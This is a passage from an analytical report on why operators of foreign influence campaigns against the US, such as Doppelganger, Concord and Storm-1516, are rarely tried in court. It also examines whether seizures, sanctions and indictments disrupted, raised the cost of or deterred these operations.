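| Internet Research Agency and Project Lakhta | 14 | At least 13 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
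| Chinese police unit | 34 | 0 | 34 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iranians, 2020 US election | 6 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Iranians, 2024 US election | 3 | At least 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RT employees and the Tennessee company | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ionov and two FSB officers | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ionov's American partners | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Russians in Angola | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Their Angolan co-defendants | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

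None of the 58 foreigners whom American prosecutors charged has reached a courtroom. More than half of them were charged in the single Chinese complaint. All eight people whom a government could bring to court stood trial, and seven were found guilty. The contrast is clearest in the Florida indictment, in which the same grand jury charged members of both groups over the same scheme.

The sample leaves out some European cases. Ukrainian police have repeatedly raided bot farms in Ukraine since 2022, and prosecutors elsewhere in Europe have pursued people accused of working for Russian propaganda outlets. Including those cases would add arrests and probably convictions, mostly of local partners. Sealed indictments would add to the number of people charged.

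The four AI cases at the top of the table produced no charges, and the announcements of charges in the other cases do not mention AI. These cases don't show that AI protects operators from indictment, because four cases are very few and the Internet Research Agency and the 2020 Iranian campaign came before the tools were good enough to matter much. Officials also chose a different approach to Meliorator. When the US Department of Justice announced that operation, Deputy Attorney General Lisa Monaco promised to "prioritize disruptive actions" with foreign partners and companies, and spoke of shutting down bot farms and seizing domains.

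All the American charges in the table date from 2024 or earlier. JBM reports that the Trump administration regards its predecessor's work against foreign influence as an attack on free speech and has significantly scaled it back. That change would explain a lack of new indictments, though some may exist under seal. The Justice Department still acts against such operations, and in March 2026 it seized Iranian domains. One message it quotes from that case offered $250,000 for the killing and beheading of two people. A threat like that would support the same kind of charge as the one against the Chinese officers, regardless of the administration's views on propaganda.

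### What prosecutors say an indictment achieves

Prosecutors who announce these cases emphasize exposure more than punishment. Monaco described the approach behind the RT indictment as "exposing the hidden hand" of foreign adversaries. The indictment, the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Kostiantyn Kalashnikov and Elena Afanasyeva* (2024), quotes RT's editor-in-chief on an "entire empire of covert projects" aimed at Western audiences. Platforms, journalists and foreign governments can compare the names, payments and messages in it with their own information.

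Exposing an operation does not require an indictment, however. The FBI's affidavit on Doppelganger made at least as much evidence public without charging anyone. An indictment also commits prosecutors to accusing a particular person of a particular crime, and they may one day have to prove it.

Prosecutors also hope to restrict where the defendants can go. When they announced the case over the 2020 election, Damian Williams, the US attorney in Manhattan, said that Kazemi and Kashian would "forever look over their shoulders". The two were 24 and 27 at the time, and American arrest warrants do not expire, so the charges could affect where they work, study and take holidays for decades. In 2024, Attorney General Merrick Garland told reporters that suspects abroad have sometimes ended up in US custody long after being charged, according to Worthy News' *US Charges Three Members of Iran's Revolutionary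 Guards Corps*.

Other governments can also act on a public charge. Foreign police can detain a traveller on an American request, and foreign ministries can use the allegations in their own sanctions decisions. American agencies time their measures to reinforce one another. On the day prosecutors announced the charges against Kazemi and Kashian, the Treasury sanctioned both men, four colleagues and their company, and the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about the two men. A reward of that size is presumably meant for someone who knows them, such as a colleague.

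Officials also claim a deterrent effect. Matthew Graves, then the US attorney in Washington, said the 2024 Iranian indictment should show anyone tempted to copy the defendants that American investigators can gather evidence around the world. That is already clear to the named defendants, but it is less obvious that it would worry a colleague who has not been named and has no plans to leave Iran.

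Officials less often mention a procedural benefit of indictment. Most federal crimes must be charged within five years, and an indictment within that period keeps the case alive while the defendant stays away. A complaint generally does not, so the case against the 34 Chinese officers may depend on whether a grand jury indicts them in time, if one has not already done so in secret.

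## Why operators abroad are almost never tried

American prosecutors can charge an operator in Moscow without Russia's help, but they cannot hold a trial until the operator is in court. Russia's constitution forbids extradition, the obvious way to get the operator there.

### Custody

Article 61 of the Russian constitution bars the extradition of Russian citizens. In 1995, the minister Baroness Chalker told the House of Lords that this was "not an unusual position" and that many EU countries had similar provisions (UK Parliament, *HL Deb 16 March 1995 vol 562 c51WA*, 1995). Germany and France, for example, do not extradite their own citizens to the United States, but they can try them at home for crimes committed abroad, and sometimes do. Russian law allows this too, but Russian prosecutors are not going to charge people for work the Kremlin ordered.

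The United States has no extradition treaty with Russia, China or Iran. A treaty would probably change little, because Chinese law protects Chinese citizens from extradition and many treaties let a country refuse to surrender its own nationals. Russia can extradite foreigners but has no obligation to send them to the United States. For example, Edward Snowden, the American intelligence contractor who leaked secret files, has lived in Russia since 2013 and became a citizen in 2022.

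Operators are easier to arrest when they travel. Vladislav Klyushin owned M-13, a Moscow company that sold media-monitoring software and whose clients included the Russian Presidential Administration. Swiss police arrested him in March 2021 when he arrived for a skiing holiday, and Switzerland extradited him that December. A Boston jury later convicted him of trading on stolen company earnings reports, and a judge sentenced him to nine years. Klyushin was a private contractor with a Kremlin client, much like Ilya Gambashidze of the Social Design Agency (SDA), though his case did not involve propaganda. His co-defendant Ivan Yermakov, a former military intelligence officer whom prosecutors had also charged with hacking during the 2016 US election, stayed in Russia and remains at large.

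Klyushin's alleged crimes also made extradition easier. Most countries extradite someone only if the conduct would be a crime under their own law, and hacking and fraud are crimes almost everywhere. Failing to register under FARA, the US law on foreign agents, has no equivalent in many countries. That could make it harder to extradite the two RT employees charged over the Tennessee media company if they were arrested abroad, because their money laundering charge also depends on the FARA violation. Sanctions charges can raise the same problem. Canada had no matching sanctions on Iran when it arrested the Huawei executive Meng Wanzhou at Washington's request in 2018. The extradition case went ahead because prosecutors accused her of deceiving a bank, which is also a crime in Canada.

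The Florida and Angolan cases suggest that most operators abroad avoid trial because they are not in custody. But lack of custody does not explain why prosecutors charged nobody over Meliorator or Doppelganger, since a grand jury can indict someone who is abroad.

### Trying someone who is absent

If Russia will not hand over an operator, an American federal court may not start the trial without them, although it may continue a trial if the defendant flees partway through. Michael Crosby, whom prosecutors accused of a fraud involving commemorative medallions, disappeared before his trial in Minnesota in October 1988. After several days the judge started without him, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court unanimously overturned the conviction in 1993. According to the opinion published by FindLaw, a defendant who flees halfway through a trial must realise that it could continue, but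 one who never appears may not.

The justices based that decision on Federal Rule of Criminal Procedure 43 and declined to say whether the Constitution also forbids such a trial. Congress could therefore change the rule, but the new version would face a challenge under the Sixth Amendment, which gives defendants the right to confront the witnesses against them. Prosecutors would argue that an operator who knows about the charges and stays in Moscow has given up that right. They would need evidence that the operator knew, and it would be easier to find for a well-known manager than for a junior translator.

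Ukraine has allowed trials in absentia for serious crimes since 2014. The authorities publish the summons in an official newspaper and online, and the state provides a lawyer if the defendant does not hire one. In 2019 a Kyiv court sentenced the former president Viktor Yanukovych, who had fled to Russia, to 13 years for treason. Ukrainian courts have also convicted Russian propagandists. In 2023 one sentenced the RT presenter Anton Krasovsky to five years after he called on air for Ukrainian children to be drowned. He broadcast under his own name, so prosecutors did not have to identify him.

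A trial in absentia can still establish what happened. In November 2022 a Dutch court convicted three men over the shooting down of flight MH17, which killed 298 people, and sentenced them to life in prison. It acquitted a fourth defendant, Oleg Pulatov, the only one who had sent lawyers. The judges had examined years of evidence, and their findings gave the victims' families an authoritative account. But none of the three has begun the sentence, although Russia imprisoned one of them, Igor Girkin, for criticising how the Kremlin was running the war in Ukraine.

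Convictions in absentia also carry limited weight abroad. Under European human rights law, a person convicted without knowing about the trial must be able to get a new one. American courts treat a foreign conviction in absentia as little more than an accusation when they decide on extradition. A European conviction of the SDA's managers could establish facts and perhaps support confiscating any property they own in Europe, but it would not make them much easier to arrest.

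### Official immunity

An operator who ended up in court might claim immunity for acts on behalf of a foreign state. International law gives presidents, prime ministers and foreign ministers full immunity from foreign criminal courts while they hold office. Accredited diplomats have similar protection in the country where they serve. Other officials can claim immunity only for official acts, and governments disagree about whether this covers secret operations against another country. Sergei Kiriyenko, a deputy chief of staff in the Kremlin, would be in this last group.

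In the United States, judges usually give considerable weight to the government's view on whether an official has immunity. When the Justice Department charges an official, it signals that the executive branch does not recognise that person's immunity. The department has charged officers of Russian, Chinese and Iranian security services despite their official positions.

Contractors have an even weaker claim to immunity. NSO Group, an Israeli spyware firm, argued that it shared the immunity of the governments that used its software. In 2021 an appeals court in California rejected this because NSO was a private company. That was a civil case, but SDA employees would find it hard to do better in a criminal one. RT's employees have a slightly better argument because the state owns RT. But the Supreme Court held in 2023, in a case about the Turkish state bank Halkbank, that the statute protecting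 foreign states from lawsuits does not protect them from prosecution.

Immunity is therefore almost never the reason these operators are not tried. It may matter more when officials decide whether to bring charges, because American intelligence officers also hack foreign targets and run covert operations. *How the Concord Management Prosecution Fell Apart*, from emptywheel, notes that indictments of Chinese and Russian officers have raised fears that other governments will arrest American officers when they travel.

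### Secret evidence and the Concord case

Concord Management and Consulting, a Russian company, appeared in an American court in one influence case, but only through its lawyers. Yevgeny Prigozhin allegedly used it to fund the Internet Research Agency, a troll farm. According to the 2018 indictment, the wider project's monthly budget had passed 73 million roubles, or about $1.25 million, by September 2016. Concord allegedly moved the money through the bank accounts of 14 affiliates and labelled it as payment for software.

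Prosecutors probably did not expect any of the defendants to respond. But on 9 May 2018, two lawyers from the American firm Reed Smith pleaded not guilty for Concord, according to Courthouse News' *Feds Move to Drop Charges Against Russian Firm Filed in Mueller Probe*. A company can attend its trial through a lawyer, so Prigozhin could defend the case without leaving Russia.

Concord was also now entitled to see much of the evidence. Prosecutors gave its lawyers about 4 million documents and marked 3.2 million of them as sensitive, according to *United States v. Concord Management and Consulting LLC* (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia). The sensitive documents were not classified, but they described how investigators had identified the people behind the operation and contained information about witnesses and uncharged suspects. Prosecutors asked Judge Dabney Friedrich to order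 that these files stay in Reed Smith's American offices and that Prigozhin see none of them until he came to court to answer the charges.

Concord Management and Consulting (2018) objected that no reported case had approved such a broad restriction on unclassified evidence. The objection was reasonable, because a company can hardly prepare a defence if its managers cannot see what it is accused of doing. In June 2018 Friedrich imposed most of the restrictions but let Concord ask for permission to show particular files to named people, including Prigozhin. A government lawyer outside the prosecution team handled these requests so that prosecutors would not learn the defence's strategy.

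That October a new Twitter account claimed to have hacked a Russian server and obtained all the evidence in the case. It linked to more than 300,000 files. Most were junk, but over 1,000 matched files prosecutors had given to the defence, according to the Department of Justice's *Government's Opposition to Defendant's Motion for Approval to Disclose Discovery* (2019). The folder names matched too, although they had never been public. The matching files came from the less sensitive group of evidence and included many memes the troll farm had already posted. Prosecutors concluded that someone had mixed real evidence with irrelevant files to make the investigation look empty. Concord's lawyers suspected a scam using older stolen data, and said their contractor had found no sign of a break-in. Nobody has publicly established who did it.

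Two months later Concord asked to send all the sensitive documents to its staff in Russia. Courthouse News reported that Friedrich sympathised at a hearing with the difficulty the restrictions caused the defence. Fortune (2019) warned that her ruling could force the government to drop the case. In August 2019 she settled on a compromise that let Concord's staff, including Prigozhin, read most of the documents in Russia. They had to do so in an office with a locked storage room, on computers with no internet connection, and with someone from Reed Smith present. About a quarter of the documents had to stay in the United States, partly because she had no way to enforce her orders in Russia.

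Concord also challenged the charge itself. Friedrich refused to dismiss it in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion*, but she later ordered prosecutors to specify which disclosure laws the defendants were accused of conspiring to undermine. In November 2019, prosecutors obtained a revised indictment, which also alleged that the trolls had led unwitting Americans to act as unregistered foreign agents. According to emptywheel, this theory may have required different evidence. Friedrich denied Concord's request for the government's files on the sanctions against Prigozhin because they were irrelevant to the charge.

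Prosecutors then demanded Concord's internet addresses, payment records and Prigozhin's calendar entries for specified dates. The company's lawyers would not say whether it had complied, and it sent no representative to explain. Instead, Prigozhin submitted a sworn statement from Russia saying that the company had no such calendar entries and that its internet providers could not supply the addresses. Prosecutors believed parts of the statement were false, but on 5 March 2020 Friedrich declined to hold Concord in contempt.

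By then prosecutors also had a problem with secret evidence. They had planned to use only unclassified evidence against Concord, but a classification decision, probably made that winter, meant they could no longer use some of it openly. Under the Classified Information Procedures Act, a judge can let prosecutors remove classified details from what they give the defence, or replace them with a summary or an admission of the relevant facts, as the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in an unrelated case. If the judge decides that no substitute is fair to the defendant, prosecutors must reveal the information, do without it or drop the charge. The Concord prosecutors said they had to choose between "a materially weaker case and the compromise of classified material".

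On 16 March 2020, with the trial due to begin in April, prosecutors asked Judge Friedrich to dismiss the charge. *U.S. Moves to Dismiss Case Against Company Linked to IRA Troll Farm* (Jurecic, 2020) quotes their statement that Concord had "no exposure to meaningful punishment". A company cannot go to prison, and Concord had no presence in the United States, so it could have ignored a fine. Prosecutors also accused Concord of using the case to learn how American investigators work. Friedrich agreed the same day and permanently dismissed the charge against Concord and a sister company, according to emptywheel's *Yevgeniy Prigozhin Wins His Asymmetric Legal War against DOJ*. The charges against Prigozhin and the other individuals remained.

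Some critics suspected that William Barr, then attorney general, had sabotaged the case by classifying the evidence. emptywheel found no evidence for this but could not rule it out. It pointed out that Barr could have stopped the case more easily by blocking the revised indictment in November. The government's own explanation is plausible. A trial would have revealed more about its methods, and a conviction would have brought no real penalty. If Prigozhin had been in custody, prosecutors might have accepted the risk of revealing those methods.

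The bot farm and fake news cases differ in how much they depend on secrets. In the Meliorator and Center for Geopolitical Expertise cases, the evidence that Russian intelligence officers were in charge is secret. A Doppelganger trial would expose fewer secrets because prosecutors have already published some of the SDA's internal files, although the defence would surely ask how the FBI got them.

### The change of policy in 2025

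On 5 February 2025, the day she became attorney general, Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in the Department of Justice's *General Policy Regarding Charging, Plea Negotiations, and Sentencing* (2025). She also limited criminal charges under FARA and section 951, the law on unregistered agents of foreign governments, to conduct "similar to more traditional espionage by foreign government actors". For other conduct covered by those laws, she told the responsible unit to focus on civil enforcement, regulations and guidance.

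Bondi's stated reasons were to free resources for "more pressing priorities" and to end "risks of further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion". The priorities she listed included immigration, drug cartels and gangs. "Weaponization" refers to the administration's claim that its predecessors had used criminal law against political opponents. In the same memo, she also listed hostile states among the country's main threats.

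The task force began in 2017. According to CyberScoop's *DOJ disbands foreign influence task force, limits scope of FARA prosecutions* (2025), it coordinated investigations across the FBI's 56 field offices and shared information with intelligence agencies, election officials and technology companies, and Bondi gave no further explanation for closing it. NBC Connecticut (2025) emphasised that she closed it despite years of warnings from American intelligence agencies. Fortune (2025) saw the closure as part of a softer approach to Russia, because the department also closed a unit that had been seizing Russian oligarchs' assets.

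Chuck Grassley, the Republican chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, welcomed the closure but wanted "very aggressive" civil enforcement, according to *Bondi DOJ Pivots on Approach to National Security Enforcement* (Ariail, Stanford and colleagues, 2025). Supporters of the new policy could point to the department's uneven record in court. Juries acquitted Greg Craig, a former White House counsel, in 2019 and Tom Barrack, a Trump fundraiser, in 2022. These cases involved lobbying and political access rather than covert propaganda, but prosecutors used the same group of laws.

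Civil enforcement of the Foreign Agents Registration Act is weak even against people in the United States. Hong, Ricciardelli and colleagues (2025) explain in *Attorney General Announces Shift in Foreign Agents Registration Act Enforcement Priorities* that it lets the Justice Department seek a court order but not a fine. Such an order could make a consultant in Washington register or stop work, but an operator in Moscow could ignore it.

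The memo leaves prosecutors free to use other laws, including those on sanctions, money laundering, fraud and trademarks. They could still charge the SDA's managers under the theory they used to seize the Doppelganger domains. Ariail and colleagues note that another memo issued the same day removed some of the approvals prosecutors needed for sanctions charges. This could lead to more cases, although the change may apply only to drug cartels and other criminal organisations.

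The department has continued to act against foreign operations that involve violence, as when it seized the Iranian domains in March 2026. That September, under Bondi's successor, Todd Blanche, it charged Russian agents with plotting attacks in the United States and elsewhere, according to *DOJ charges Russian agents with plotting attacks, including in the U.S.* (Lucas, 2026). No new indictment of a foreign operator for covert propaganda alone has become public since the memo.

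The policy could change again. An attorney general can withdraw the memo at any time, according to fara.us, a website about the foreign agents law. Prosecutors have the usual five years to bring FARA and section 951 charges, so an administration taking office in January 2029 could still charge conduct from early 2024 onwards. Congress extended the limit for sanctions offences to ten years in April 2024, so prosecutors have until at least 2032 to bring sanctions charges for most of what the Doppelganger team did.

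The memo came too late to explain why no foreign operator stood trial in the United States before 2025, or why prosecutors charged nobody when they seized the Meliorator and Doppelganger domains in 2024. It probably matters more for local partners, whom American courts can try, because it restricts the use of section 951, the law behind the Florida convictions. The activists convicted there worked with a man whom FSB officers directed, but they organised protests and published articles rather than stealing secrets, so it is unclear whether prosecutors would bring the same case now.

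### Prisoner exchanges and friendly governments

A convicted operator may be released early in a prisoner exchange. On 1 August 2024 Klyushin returned to Russia in an exchange that freed the American journalist Evan Gershkovich and 15 other prisoners held in Russia and Belarus. Klyushin had by then served more than three years, including his detention in Switzerland. In 2022 the United States had exchanged the arms dealer Viktor Bout for the basketball player Brittney Griner. Exchanges do not prevent trials, but they make prosecution less attractive, because the sentence may be cut short and Russia has a reason to arrest more Americans to trade.

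Governments are also reluctant to prosecute their allies' operations. In May 2024, OpenAI and Meta reported removing accounts linked to STOIC, an Israeli marketing firm that had used AI to write comments for accounts posing as Americans. American journalists later reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs had paid about $2 million for the campaign, which targeted members of Congress. The ministry denied involvement. The United States has an extradition treaty with Israel, which extradites its citizens under certain conditions, but no charges or sanctions over the campaign are publicly known.

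The United States has benefited from similar restraint. In 2024 journalists revealed that the American military had used fake accounts during the pandemic to discredit China's Covid-19 vaccine in the Philippines. The Philippines has an extradition treaty with the United States, and its senators held a hearing, but no prosecution is publicly known.

A prosecution involving an ally can also stall after charges are filed. In 2024 prosecutors accused Sue Mi Terry, a former CIA analyst living in New York, of working for the South Korean government without registering, which she denied. By October 2026 they had agreed to defer the prosecution, according to fara.us. They may have done so because of the 2025 memo, South Korea's status as an ally or problems with the evidence.

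### Which barrier matters most

These cases make it possible to see what happens when one barrier is missing and the others remain.

| Case | Barrier that was missing | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Florida activists | Custody, because they lived in the United States | Trial and convictions |
| Vladislav Klyushin | Custody, because Switzerland extradited him | Trial and conviction, then an exchange |
| Concord Management | Absence, because a company can appear through lawyers | Charge dropped before trial |
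| MH17 defendants | Absence, because Dutch law allows such trials | Three convictions, but nobody has begun a sentence |
| STOIC | The lack of an extradition treaty | No known charges |

Custody has the greatest effect on whether a charged person stands trial. When they had a defendant in court, prosecutors overcame a free-speech defence in Florida and, in Boston, the absence of a co-defendant who worked for Russian military intelligence. If the defendant is not in custody, changing the other rules leads to a verdict that nobody can enforce or, as with Concord, a case that harms the government more than it could help.

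If Russia handed over everyone the United States asked for, secret evidence would become the main obstacle in cases that depend on intelligence. Prosecutors could probably try Gambashidze using the SDA's own documents and records from American companies, but they might not be able to prove the FSB's role in Meliorator without revealing how another agency discovered it.

Policy matters more at an earlier stage, when officials decide whom to charge. The STOIC case suggests that they may not bring charges even where extradition is possible, although outsiders cannot tell whether they had enough evidence. The lack of public charges over Doppelganger also looks like a choice, because prosecutors had already persuaded a judge that there was probable cause to believe its operators had committed crimes. Prosecutors may have thought an indictment would add little after the sanctions and seizures,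 or they may have obtained one in secret.

### Proposed remedies

Congress could allow trials in absentia for people who clearly know about the charges and refuse to come. It could require a court-appointed lawyer and guarantee a new trial if the defendant later appears. This would produce a public ruling on evidence that currently appears only in the government's affidavits. But the lawyer would need access to the evidence, so prosecutors could face the same disclosure problem as in the Concord case, again with no prospect of punishing anyone. A lawyer whose client will not cooperate also has little chance of exposing mistakes. And the United States would find it harder to object to Russia's existing practice of convicting exiled journalists in absentia.

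Prosecutors could try to arrest more operators abroad by keeping indictments sealed and asking friendly countries to watch for the defendants. This worked with Klyushin, who did not know that American prosecutors were after him. But in influence cases officials also want to warn voters and platforms about the operation, which is harder to do in secret, and operators who see their names published know to stay at home. Secrecy would come too late for the SDA's managers, whom the FBI named in 2024.

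Arresting suspects when they travel can also fail or provoke retaliation. Artem Uss, a Russian businessman whom the United States wanted for evading sanctions, escaped from house arrest near Milan in March 2023, a day after an Italian court approved his extradition. After Canada arrested Meng, China detained two Canadians for nearly three years. A government might accept that risk to prosecute a hacker who had shut down hospitals, but perhaps not to prosecute someone who wrote fake comments.

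Rewards, like the one the State Department offered for information on the two Iranians charged in the 2020 election case, might persuade a colleague to reveal who an operator is or when that person plans to travel. Rewards help when investigators lack a name or need a witness. In the Doppelganger case, investigators already have the names, and no informant can legally deliver a Russian citizen from Moscow to an American court. A Russian who sells information to the US government also risks a treason charge, which can bring a life sentence, and would probably have to leave the country before collecting the money.

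## Checking whether the measures worked

Governments almost never get operators into court, so the case for seizures, sanctions and indictments depends mainly on how these measures affect operators who stay in their own countries. Officials have claimed several benefits, which are easier to check separately. For example, a seizure might take a website offline without doing its owner much harm, and a warning might help voters without leading any operators in Moscow to quit.

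| Aim | What success would look like | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Interruption | The operation stops or slows down | Days offline, accounts lost, posts per day before and after |
| Cost | The operation becomes more expensive to run | Price of new domains, hosting and staff time, compared with the budget |
| Deterrence | People quit or refuse the work, or sponsors stop paying | Departures, cancelled contracts, fewer new operations |
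| Public warning | Platforms, allies and voters act on the information | Accounts removed, sanctions by other countries, the share of people who recognise the material |

No known controlled test has measured any of these effects. Researchers can compare an operation before and after a measure, but Doppelganger is hard to assess this way because so much happened in the second half of 2024. Hosting companies dropped it, someone leaked its internal files, the FBI seized its domains, and the US election it had targeted took place. Meliorator is even harder to assess. X suspended all the known accounts, but no outsider has published figures on what the operators did next.

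### How quickly the websites returned

Doppelganger's operators registered twelve replacement domains within a day of the seizures on 4 September 2024, some seconds apart, according to DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024). They kept the old names and changed only the endings, so rrn.media became rrn.so. The new sites used the same Google Analytics accounts as the old ones, which is strong evidence that the same people ran them. The sites DFRLab names are all invented outlets, not copies of real newspapers.

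DFRLab measured the sites' output using their sitemaps, the files that list a website's pages for search engines. The sites published about as many articles per day after the seizures as before. By the end of September, RRN's sitemap listed more than 31,000 articles going back to March 2022. RRN published most stories in about nine languages, and the count includes every translation, so the number of separate stories is probably nearer 4,000. Most of the other sites had published between 1,080 and 1,242 articles each.

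Sitemaps show that the staff kept writing, but not whether anyone could read the articles. The operators had copied their old articles to the new addresses, so a site's record could look unbroken even if it had been offline for a day or two. Sitemaps also don't show that the operators lost the use of every existing link to a seized address, because those links now led to an FBI notice.

All but one of the replacement domains used Namecheap, which the FBI had just served with orders for six others. A US court could have issued further orders to the company, and the new US sanctions on ANO Dialog had simplified the legal case. No second round of seizures is publicly known. The evidence therefore shows that one round of seizures achieved little, but leaves open whether repeated seizures would work.

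Seizures would be difficult to repeat quickly. Thomas Rid, a historian of disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, guesses that the Justice Department spent six to nine months on the Doppelganger affidavit. Newspapers can file complaints against domains that imitate theirs, but this is slow too. According to EU DisinfoLab (2024), a research group in Brussels, Le Parisien filed a complaint about leparisien.re four days after someone registered it. The paper won after 56 days and received the domain 15 days later.

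The network was still running in 2026, with RRN at a Turkish domain, rrn.com.tr. DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) examined 48 of the network's domains and found that the operators had registered them in two bursts, in mid-2022 and September 2024, usually for only one or two years. DomainTools suggests that the operators either held spare domains in advance or could buy them quickly. The registration times DFRLab found suggest that they bought them quickly, at least for those twelve domains.

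### Posts, broken links and real readers

The operation was much less steady on X than on its websites. Researchers at Alliance4Europe and partner organisations identified its accounts by their shared profile features and posting pattern, and counted 959 posts between 3 November and 4 December 2024 (Nazari, 2024, *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions*). Together, the accounts averaged 18 posts a day in the first week, then almost stopped for two weeks. They posted more than 200 times on 24 November and averaged 62 posts a day after that.

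For several months before late November, the links in these posts had not led to Doppelganger's articles, but the operators had kept posting them. This is the longest documented interruption, and its cause is unknown. The FBI's seizures may have caused it, though the FBI mostly took the final websites and not the forwarding addresses that X users clicked. A July 2024 report by Qurium, a Swedish organisation that investigates hosting, may also have caused it. According to Qurium's *When Kehr meets VexTrio*, several hosting and connectivity companies dropped Doppelganger after that report, and the operators had to rebuild much of their infrastructure. Nazari suggests lazy contractors as a third explanation. Staff with a quota of posts to meet have little reason to check whether the links work.

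X's counters recorded about 4.1 million views for the 959 posts, or roughly 4,300 each. Nazari warns that the SDA may have used bots to inflate this figure. A genuine view means only that a post appeared on someone's screen, and about a third of the posts had no link to a Doppelganger site. DFRLab found no sign that the replacement websites spread widely on social media. In May 2024, before the seizures, OpenAI rated Doppelganger and four other operations on a six-point scale of how far they had spread beyond their own accounts, and none scored above two.

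The SDA claimed far more. Ukrinform's *Putin's troll factory leak exposes Russian campaign to undermine Ukraine, manipulate EU* quotes an internal report in which the firm took credit for 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, or about 280,000 a day. The same files list eight "commentators" and one bot farm operator. If the commentators had written all the comments themselves, each would have averaged about 35,000 a day. The firm must have automated nearly all of them, counted something other than comments, or made the number up.

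Other trackers also found Doppelganger active after the seizures. CeMAS (2024), a German research centre, reported in November 2024 that the operation's material was still available on X despite repeated complaints. ISD's *Assessment of Foreign Manipulation and Interference in the 2025 Polish Presidential Election* (2025) lists Doppelganger among the significant operations around that vote. In May 2024, after the EU and US listings of the SDA but before the seizures, EU DisinfoLab (2024) had already concluded that takedowns and sanctions had caused "slowdowns rather than shutdowns", and that the operators had responded by using even more web addresses and advertisements.

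### What the replacements cost

The operators paid $42.90 for rrn.media. That is probably more than a typical domain costs, since many endings are cheaper, but it allows a rough comparison with the SDA's budgets.

The SDA's total budget is not public. According to Shomrim's *Leaked Kremlin Files Reveal Russian Plot to Spread Chaos Across Europe*, its proposal for a fake research institute in Israel budgeted 8.8 million roubles (about $125,000) for the first six months, plus about 3 million roubles a month for content and promotion. That comes to 26.8 million roubles, or about $380,000, over the six months.

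| Purchase at $42.90 per domain | Total | Share of the $380,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The twelve replacements | $515 | 0.1% |
| All 32 seized domains, once | $1,373 | 0.4% |
| All 32 domains, every week for six months | About $35,700 | 9.4% |

The institute may never have opened, but actual spending supports the same conclusion. CheckFirst estimates that the SDA spent at least $338,000 on advertising in the EU after the EU sanctioned it, about 250 times the price of 32 domains.

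Labour adds little to the cost. If a technician needed a full working day to move each site, moving all 32 would take one person about six weeks, and the SDA has more than 100 staff. The Justice Department's costs are unknown, but a 277-page court filing must have cost far more than $1,373 to prepare.

Losing a hosting company or an advertising account probably disrupts an operation more than losing a domain, because a replacement is harder to find and set up. Sanctions are supposed to cut off such services, but companies and national authorities apply them unevenly. EU DisinfoLab (2026) reports that the SDA was still using services based in the EU despite the asset freeze, and attributes this to proxies, fragmented enforcement, a lack of notification and the limited information that platforms share. Getting European companies to identify the SDA among their customers would probably hinder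 it more than adding another caricaturist to the sanctions list.

### Whether anyone stopped

Deterrence is the hardest aim to measure, because people who turn down a job at the SDA leave no public record. Martin notes that most of the SDA employees whom the EU listed in November 2026 were already under British sanctions. If they still worked there, the British sanctions had not made them leave. But the EU may have listed some of them for past work, and nobody has published figures on staff turnover.

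In late 2025, after more than two years of EU sanctions and a year after the FBI published the SDA's files, the SDA was still planning campaigns with the Kremlin's support. It wrote a plan to help Viktor Orbán win Hungary's April 2026 election, and the Kremlin endorsed it. The Irish Times' *Kremlin backs covert campaign to keep Viktor Orban in power* (2026), a Financial Times report, describes a different method from that of Doppelganger, which cloned newspapers. The SDA would design memes and videos in Russia and have Hungarians with large followings post them. It picked out about 50 pro-Orbán figures and about 30 opposition figures who might also spread its content, and planned to approach influencers through go-betweens. The Kremlin's spokesman suggested that the report was based on a fake.

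Exposure and domain seizures may have pushed the SDA towards this approach, because the FBI can't seize a Hungarian influencer's account the way it can seize a .com address. Another reason, given in the plan, is that open Russian support "could have the opposite effect" on Hungarian voters. Local influencers are in principle easier to prosecute than staff in Moscow, but these influencers lived under a government that the operation was trying to keep in office and that denied any Russian interference.

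The SDA was also active before Armenia's parliamentary election on 7 June 2026. The Insider identified the firm's Andrey Perla as one of the people coordinating disinformation there. Pro-Kremlin networks spread false stories about Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan's health and a coming war with Russia. According to RazomUA, Reuters cited Western officials who considered the campaign second in scale only to the one before Moldova's 2025 election.

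Much of the Armenian material came from Storm-1516, which researchers track separately from Doppelganger. It stages or fabricates videos of supposed witnesses, publishes them on fake news sites and relies on pro-Russian accounts to spread them. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) examined 45 Storm-1516 campaigns against Armenia since spring 2025, or about three a month. The French agency VIGINUM had counted 77 Storm-1516 operations against all countries between August 2023 and March 2025, or about four a month. In December 2024, the US Treasury sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which Britain accuses of coordinating support for Storm-1516. The two teams may define a campaign differently, but their figures show no sign of a decline after the sanctions.

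Storm-1516 was active again before the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026. In the last two weeks it released fake videos accusing three Democratic Senate candidates of sexual assault or violence, according to YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), which draws on research by the firm Graphika. Some of the videos used the name and likeness of a real former pupil of James Talarico, the candidate in Texas. In others, the operators dubbed synthetic voices over real local news broadcasts.

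Research on indictments mostly concerns hackers, and its findings are mixed. In *The Failure of the United States' Chinese-Hacking Indictment Strategy* (2018), Jack Goldsmith and Robert Williams argue that charging Chinese hackers did not deter them, since the theft of trade secrets continued and the defendants remained out of reach. The best contrary evidence is in *Red Line Drawn* (2016), in which the security firm FireEye found that intrusions by groups based in China had fallen sharply since mid-2014, shortly after the United States charged five Chinese military officers in May. But China was also reorganising its armed forces, and in 2015 it promised not to steal trade secrets after Washington threatened sanctions, so the indictment can't account for the whole decline. China also had a trade relationship to protect, so indictments may have less effect on Russia, which has much less left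 to lose with the West.

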